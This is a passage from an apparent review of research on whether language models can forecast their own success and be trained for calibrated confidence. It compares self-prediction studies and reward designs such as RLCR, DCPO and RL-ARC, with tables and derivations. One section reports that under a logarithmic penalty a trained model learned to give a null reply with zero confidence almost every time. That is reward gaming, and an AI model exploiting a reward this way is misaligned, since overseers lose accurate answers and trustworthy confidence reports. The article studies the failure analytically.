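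On new trivia questions, 650 were answered correctly only by the curated model and 826 only by the web model. The table gives the average forecast on each set.

| Questions | Curated model's forecast | Web model's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Only the curated model was right | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| Only the web model was right | 40.8% | 47.7% |

A shared scale of difficulty can't explain this pattern, because both models would then rate the same set of questions as easier. But the differences are small, and each model's average forecast was below 50% even on the questions that only it got right. Each head could also have learned from its training data which topics its model was good at, and an outside model could learn the same thing from that data.

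Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained each model to predict its own success and the other's. Both models predicted the curated model's success with an AUROC of 0.863. The web model predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 for the curated model's predictions of the web model's success. They call these findings mixed but encouraging.

The web model may simply have been a better starting point for any such predictor. If that adds $d$ to the AUROC, and predicting one's own success adds $s$, then

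$$s - d = 0.000, \qquad s + d = 0.026,$$

so both $s$ and $d$ are about 0.013. On this reading, private knowledge helped, but not by much.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found a much larger advantage when models predicted what they would do rather than whether they would be right. They trained each model to predict a property of its own reply to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number, without writing the reply first. They then trained other models on the same records of that model's behaviour.

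On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o then received further training that changed its behaviour but included no self-predictions. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

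The advantage didn't extend to longer replies. For example, models trained to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The advantage also disappeared when Llama and GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's were 76.5% accurate.

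Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its reply internally and then identify the relevant property of that reply. That could work for a one-word reply, but probably not for a review, and it is even less likely to work for a coding task with dozens of steps. A model that can predict its answer also can't necessarily judge whether the answer is right.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for this kind of advantage. It compared models' judgements about language with the probabilities that they and other models assigned to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict, even when only large models were compared. Llama may predict its own responses better than GPT-4o can simply because GPT-4o is less similar to it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness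 in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts, but doesn't consider it evidence that they are aware of their own processing. For forecasting, whether the advantage exists matters more than what causes it.

Models don't always predict their own behaviour better than other models can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how they would behave in altered circumstances. Each model, when trained on the other's behaviour, predicted it as well as the other model did. The paper also cites a 2026 study that found models were better than other models at predicting how hints would affect their own behaviour.

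### Private knowledge about success

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran crossed experiments on newer models, like the 2022 one. They trained each model to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether it or another model would answer correctly. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was when a model predicted its own success than when the other model in the pair predicted it. Averaging the two differences for each pair cancels any general advantage one model has as a predictor.

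| Pair | First model's advantage | Second model's advantage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated and web models, 12B (2022) | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | −0.032 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B | 0.031 | −0.006 | 0.013 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no private knowledge of whether they will be right. All four averages are positive but no larger than the noise. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC for predicting its own success was 0.719 in one experiment and 0.730 in another. Training a predictor on the results of eight models, rather than only the model in question, also made its advance predictions about 2 percentage points more accurate, evidently because much of what it needed to learn was about the questions.

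These tests could miss a model's private information about its own correctness because models often get the same questions right or wrong. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. On those questions, any information in an outside model about its own chances of being right also applies to the other model. The researchers therefore trained probes on all the questions but compared them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

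On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations had an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best probes on another model's activations, for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. There was no such advantage on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that factual success depends on what a particular model can recall, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure. Consistent with this, they found that the factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones.

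The method probably exaggerates the advantage. A probe on an outside model's activations partly learns to detect when the outside model will succeed, which usually helps but misleads the probe on exactly the questions chosen for the test. This can only happen if the activations contain something specific to the outside model, so the result still supports the existence of private information. But there isn't much of it, since the published gains imply that on TriviaQA the models' own probes had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions.

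### What improves in larger models?

If private knowledge adds only a few hundredths of AUROC, most of the 0.30 rise between Fu and colleagues' smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models must come from the larger models judging better which questions are hard, or reporting that judgment better. The same is probably true of many other reported improvements, because most studies compare a model's forecasts only with its own results.

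Judgements of finished answers show a similar pattern. Xiao and colleagues trained three sizes of Gemma 3 to judge the 4-billion-parameter model's answers. The 4-billion-parameter model judged its own answers correctly 69% of the time, while the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models judged them correctly 82% and 83% of the time. The largest model was also the most accurate judge of the other two models' answers. A larger model is more likely to be able to answer a question correctly, which helps it judge any model's answer.

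None of these studies measures private knowledge across several sizes of one model family. Xiao and colleagues' pairs come closest, with average advantages of 0.005 and 0.009 at 7 to 8 billion parameters and 0.013 at 70 to 72 billion, but the difference is too small to interpret. Ashuach and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, whose advantages on factual questions were between 0.00 and 0.02, no larger than those of the smaller models. Binder and colleagues' results hint at an increase with capability, since GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour only 0.8 percentage points better than another model did, but that study tested whether models could predict their behaviour, not whether they could predict their success.

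One could test this directly by training one fixed outside model to predict the success of every model in a family, then comparing its forecasts with each model's own. If both sets of forecasts improved equally with model size, that would suggest only that larger models are easier to predict. If the models' own forecasts improved more, that would be evidence that larger models have more private knowledge of their own abilities.

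A model that judges difficulty well and uses a sensible threshold can decline hopeless tasks without any private knowledge of its own abilities. But choosing which of two equally strong models should attempt a task depends on how they differ, and their stated forecasts currently help little with that.

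## Can models be trained to forecast their success accurately?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate their own accuracy with the P(IK) head. Damani and colleagues describe another method from that year, which fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using its measured accuracy as the target. Newer methods change the reward in reinforcement learning so that a model learns to solve problems and rate its answers at the same time. The three reward methods below train models' confidence in answers they have already given. Two other methods train models to forecast their success before attempting a problem.

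### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the ordinary RLVR reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With $q$ as the stated confidence and $z$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q-z)^2.$$

A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

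$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so reporting the true chance gives the highest average reward, $p^2$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while reporting 95% gives 0.36 − 0.35², or about 0.24. Under the ordinary reward, both reports average 0.6.

The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because when its stated confidence matches the probability $p$ that the answer is right, its expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$. Choosing a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence would make the squared error zero, but the reward would also be 0, which is less than the expected reward for an answer with any chance of being right and a matching confidence.

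Not every penalty that favours honest reports has this property. A logarithmic penalty gives a right answer $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-q)$. The best report is again $p$, but an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right now earns

$$0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx -0.31,$$

while a surely wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The wrong answer is the better choice whenever the honest one has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correct answers lowers this threshold but can't remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The squared error is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough.

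Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also reply "-1" with 0% confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to reply "-1" almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the squared penalty, it was right 34% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

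On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version didn't collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its ECE was 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the squared version. Damani and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two experiments depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompt may also matter. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs during training, and the escape was explicitly given as an option in the guessing game's prompt.

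### Results with the new reward

The table compares models after ordinary RLVR with models after RLCR, trained on the same questions.

| Model and training data | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Other tasks | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
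| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Other tasks | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.7% → 61.3% | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Other tasks | 50.8% → 49.3% | 0.48 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Other tasks | 65.5% → 65.6% | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.71 |

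AUROC rose in every row, so RLCR did more than lower the models' confidence. After RLCR, the models' confidence also distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than it did before any reinforcement learning.

Some of this gain may come from reporting information already present in the model. After ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B's token probabilities separated correct from incorrect HotpotQA answers with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for stated confidence after RLCR. But on the other tasks, token probabilities reached only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for RLCR.

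Damani and colleagues also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the first one's answers. On mathematics, the second model had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR, which uses a single model. On unfamiliar tasks, the second model's AUROC fell to 0.55, below RLCR's 0.60.

RLCR models are prompted to write a short analysis of their uncertainty before they state their confidence, but the reward improved calibration more than this prompt did. Without the analysis, the HotpotQA model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.34 of an ordinary RLVR model that did write one.

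Rewarding calibration alone worked less well. When the reward covered the whole reply, the model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence and got nothing right. When it covered only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. This version had mostly learned to be less confident. It started from an RLVR-trained model, which Damani and colleagues suggest may be a poor starting point.

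RLCR models were still overconfident on unfamiliar tasks. When one gave several different answers to the same question, its confidences often added up to more than 100%, although at most one answer could be right. The model trained on mathematics had a Brier score of 0.28 on other tasks, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

In these results, RLCR cost at most 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that the cost is larger and has a mathematical cause. Let $R$ be 1 if an attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, $\phi$ the confidence in that attempt, $c$ the average confidence over attempts at the same question, and $\ell$ the calibration loss. They compare the direction in which training should move the model to raise accuracy with the direction that improves calibration. Using a standard measure of how far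 two such directions agree, they get

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi).$$

In an overconfident model, raising $c$ increases the loss, so the derivative is positive. If the more confident attempts are right more often, the covariance is positive too, and the two directions conflict.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in half its attempts, with 95% confidence, and the same wrong answer in the other half, with 85% confidence. Its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 50%. Giving the wrong answer more often would lower its average confidence, but also its accuracy.

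The argument has three limitations. It assumes that accuracy stays fixed while confidence changes, but accuracy changes too. If the model switches a tenth of its attempts from B to A, its average confidence rises by 1 point and its accuracy by 10, so the gap between them shrinks. The conflict also disappears if the model's stated confidence is always 100%, because the covariance is then zero. Finally, the argument concerns the direction of a training step, so it doesn't contradict the result that the best possible model under RLCR is both accurate and calibrated.

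DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness, as usual, and scores the stated confidence separately. The penalty on the confidence is its absolute difference from a target, which is a weighted average of whether this attempt was right (100% or 0%) and the share of the group's attempts that were right. If 5 of 8 attempts are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 81% for a right attempt and 31% for a wrong one.

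The absolute difference is an odd choice of penalty. If the model can't distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones, the accurate report is 62.5%, which gives an average penalty of 0.23. Reporting 81% lowers the average penalty to 0.19, so the absolute difference rewards exaggeration. Ma and colleagues' proof that decoupled confidence is accurate assumes a penalty without this flaw.

DCPO nevertheless outperformed RLCR in their experiments with Qwen3-8B. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy was 60.8% and its ECE was 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. DCPO also improved ranking, with AUROCs of 0.86, 0.91 and 0.95 on MATH-500, AIME24 and AIME25, compared with 0.78, 0.82 and 0.62 for RLCR. These benchmarks resemble the training problems, so the results don't show whether the skill carries over to other subjects.

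How much accuracy RLCR lost depends on the baseline, because the ordinary model was less accurate when it also had to state its confidence, as RLCR models always do.

| Benchmark | Ordinary RLVR, no stated confidence | Ordinary RLVR, stated confidence | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC23 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC24 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME24 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
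| AIME25 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Average | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

RLCR scored 3.9 points lower on average than the first baseline and 0.9 points lower than the second, which is the fairer comparison. It beat the second baseline on three of the five benchmarks and trailed it on the two AIME sets, which are the hardest and have only 30 problems each, so a 7-point gap is about two problems. On programming tasks, RLCR scored 3 to 5 points below the baseline on the two hard sets and about 1 point below it on the easy one, though the paper reports only one ordinary baseline for these tasks.

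The reward may explain why the losses fall on hard problems. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one, which is 1.9 at 95% confidence but 0.2 at 10%. A model that has correctly learned to state low confidence on hard problems therefore gains little reward from solving one. However, GRPO, the usual training algorithm, normally rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, which would offset much of this effect.

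Lee and Lee also found that RLCR was less accurate than ordinary RLVR on mathematics, by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and 7.4 for a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. On other tasks, RLCR was more accurate than ordinary RLVR for two of the three models. Training for calibration can therefore reduce accuracy in some settings, but the loss varies too much between models to be a fixed consequence of that training. DCPO's results also suggest that separate rewards can avoid the loss. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled.

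### Ranking or lower confidence?

Lee and Lee designed RL-ARC to reduce the overconfidence that RLCR leaves on unfamiliar tasks. The model states two numbers, its confidence in the answer ($c_a$) and its confidence in the reasoning that led to it ($c_r$). The reward is the RLCR reward minus an extra penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0.4\,(c_a-c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ 0.15\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

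The penalty pulls the two numbers together when the answer is right and discourages confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The reward checks only whether the answer is correct, not whether the reasoning is sound.

Because of the extra penalty, RL-ARC rewards slight underconfidence. When an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating about 57% confidence in the answer and 46% in the reasoning. Rewarding underconfidence helps on unfamiliar tasks if the model is still overconfident there.

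The table shows results on questions unlike the mathematics problems used in training.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ECE | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | ECE | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | AUROC | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama-8B | ECE | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
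| Llama-8B | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Both methods greatly reduced calibration error but barely improved the models' ranking of their chances of success. RL-ARC was more accurate than RLCR for all three models, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Its Brier scores were 0.26, 0.23 and 0.25, so only Qwen3-8B did better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25.

Using Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and Lee randomly shuffled RL-ARC's confidence scores among the questions, which keeps their overall distribution but removes any link to particular answers. On unfamiliar tasks, ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19. Ordinary RLVR had an ECE of 0.50, so 0.31 of the 0.34 improvement remained after shuffling. Lee and Lee correctly conclude that a flatter spread of confidence can't explain all of the improvement, but it does explain most of it.

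On mathematics, ranking improved more clearly for two of the models. RL-ARC raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.61 to 0.81 for Llama-8B, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Damani and colleagues report better ranking results on unfamiliar tasks than Lee and Lee do. After RLCR on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.68 on other tasks in the first study and 0.57 in the second. The test sets and training settings differed, so it isn't clear which figure is more typical.

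### Training the forecast itself

Fu and colleagues train a model to judge in advance whether it can answer a question, and to keep that judgement accurate as it learns new facts. After ordinary training on facts, the model's judgements did not match what it knew. Their method uses two small add-ons, one for knowledge and one for the judgement.

The first stage teaches the model facts with as little disruption as possible. The model writes its own answer to a question. The researchers then replace only the part that is wrong, such as a person's name, and train the model only on the replacement. They save copies of the knowledge add-on during training.

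The second stage trains the judgement add-on using all these copies. If an early copy gets a question wrong and a later copy gets it right, the question is labelled "no" for the early copy and "yes" for the later one. The add-on can't succeed by memorizing which questions are hard, because the right judgement depends on whether the copy being judged can answer the question.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for a correct "yes" or "no" and for what follows, which is either an answer or an explanation of why it can't answer. Because the model writes a short passage of reasoning before the judgement, it could work out the answer first. Only the second stage clearly tests a forecast made before the model has worked out the answer.

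The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 trivia questions that it didn't see in training.

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 88% | 68% |
| After learning facts | 67.9% | 0.603 | 72% | 60% |
| After judgement training | 69.9% | 0.770 | 81% | 48% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 0.809 | 82% | 43% |

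Ranking clearly improved after judgement training, as AUROC rose by 0.17 while accuracy rose by 2 points. Repeated runs of the first two stages gave an average AUROC of 0.777, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The model's rate of "yes" answers also moved closer to its accuracy. The original model answered "yes" to about 81% of the questions and got 67% right, while the final model answered "yes" to about 70% and got 69% right.

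The two-channel method's final AUROC is no higher than a simpler method can achieve when the model's knowledge stays the same. EliCal, an existing way of training a model to report its confidence, reached 0.810 on the original model, although accuracy fell to 62%. After the model had learned new facts, EliCal reached only 0.618, so the advantage of the two-channel method is that it copes better when the model's knowledge changes.

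The judgement add-on becomes outdated unless it is retrained after each batch of facts. In the three-batch test described earlier, the updated model's accuracy on the test questions stayed between 64% and 66%, slightly below the original model's, so the test doesn't show how well the add-on would keep up with a model whose general knowledge keeps growing.

The last stage, reinforcement learning, also has the drawback of making the threshold less useful. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, judgement training produced graded forecasts, and a stricter threshold led to fewer but more accurate answers. After reinforcement learning, nearly every forecast was close to 0 or 1, so changing the threshold had little effect. The model from the second stage would better suit someone who needs 95% reliability for one use and 70% for another.

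Kale leaves the language model unchanged and trains a better predictor to read its activations. A "teacher" probe first learns to estimate whether an answer is right from the activations after the attempt. A "student" then learns to reproduce the teacher's estimate from the activations before the attempt, by minimizing

$$\sum_i (\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2,$$

where $t_i$ is the teacher's estimate for question $i$ and $\hat{c}_i$ is the student's. In use, only the student runs, so the forecast doesn't require an answer.

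The teacher's estimates can be more informative targets than the outcomes. Suppose a model gets two questions wrong, one because of a small slip and the other because it lacked any knowledge of the subject. Both outcomes are 0, but the teacher might give 0.6 and 0.1, so the student can learn that the first question was nearly within the model's ability. The student still can't predict anything that only the attempt reveals, such as whether the slip will happen.

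Kale reports that the student recovers much of the improvement in calibration that comes from answering first, needs few training examples, and works on new datasets within the same subject. These claims are mainly about calibration, so they are weaker evidence about ranking. They also don't show that the student would work across subjects, and earlier probes trained on trivia were nearly useless on school mathematics.

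### Larger models and longer tasks

All the reinforcement learning in these studies used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the hardest tasks were competition mathematics and short programs. None of the five studies trained a model to forecast its success on a task that takes dozens of actions, such as repairing a software project.

The RLCR reward could in principle train such forecasts, because reporting $p$ maximizes the expected reward whether the model reports it before or after the attempt. But a model that has forecast a 10% chance would receive only 0.2 more for succeeding than for failing, and one that has forecast 0% would receive nothing extra. Rewarding the forecast and the attempt separately, as DCPO does with confidence and answers, would keep the full incentive to succeed. A forecast made in advance should also predict the share of attempts in a group that succeed.

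The main obstacles are practical. Making eight attempts at every training task takes little compute for a trivia question but a lot for a task with up to 70 tool calls. The grading also has to be reliable, because automatic tests that reject correct fixes would train the model to underestimate its chance of success.
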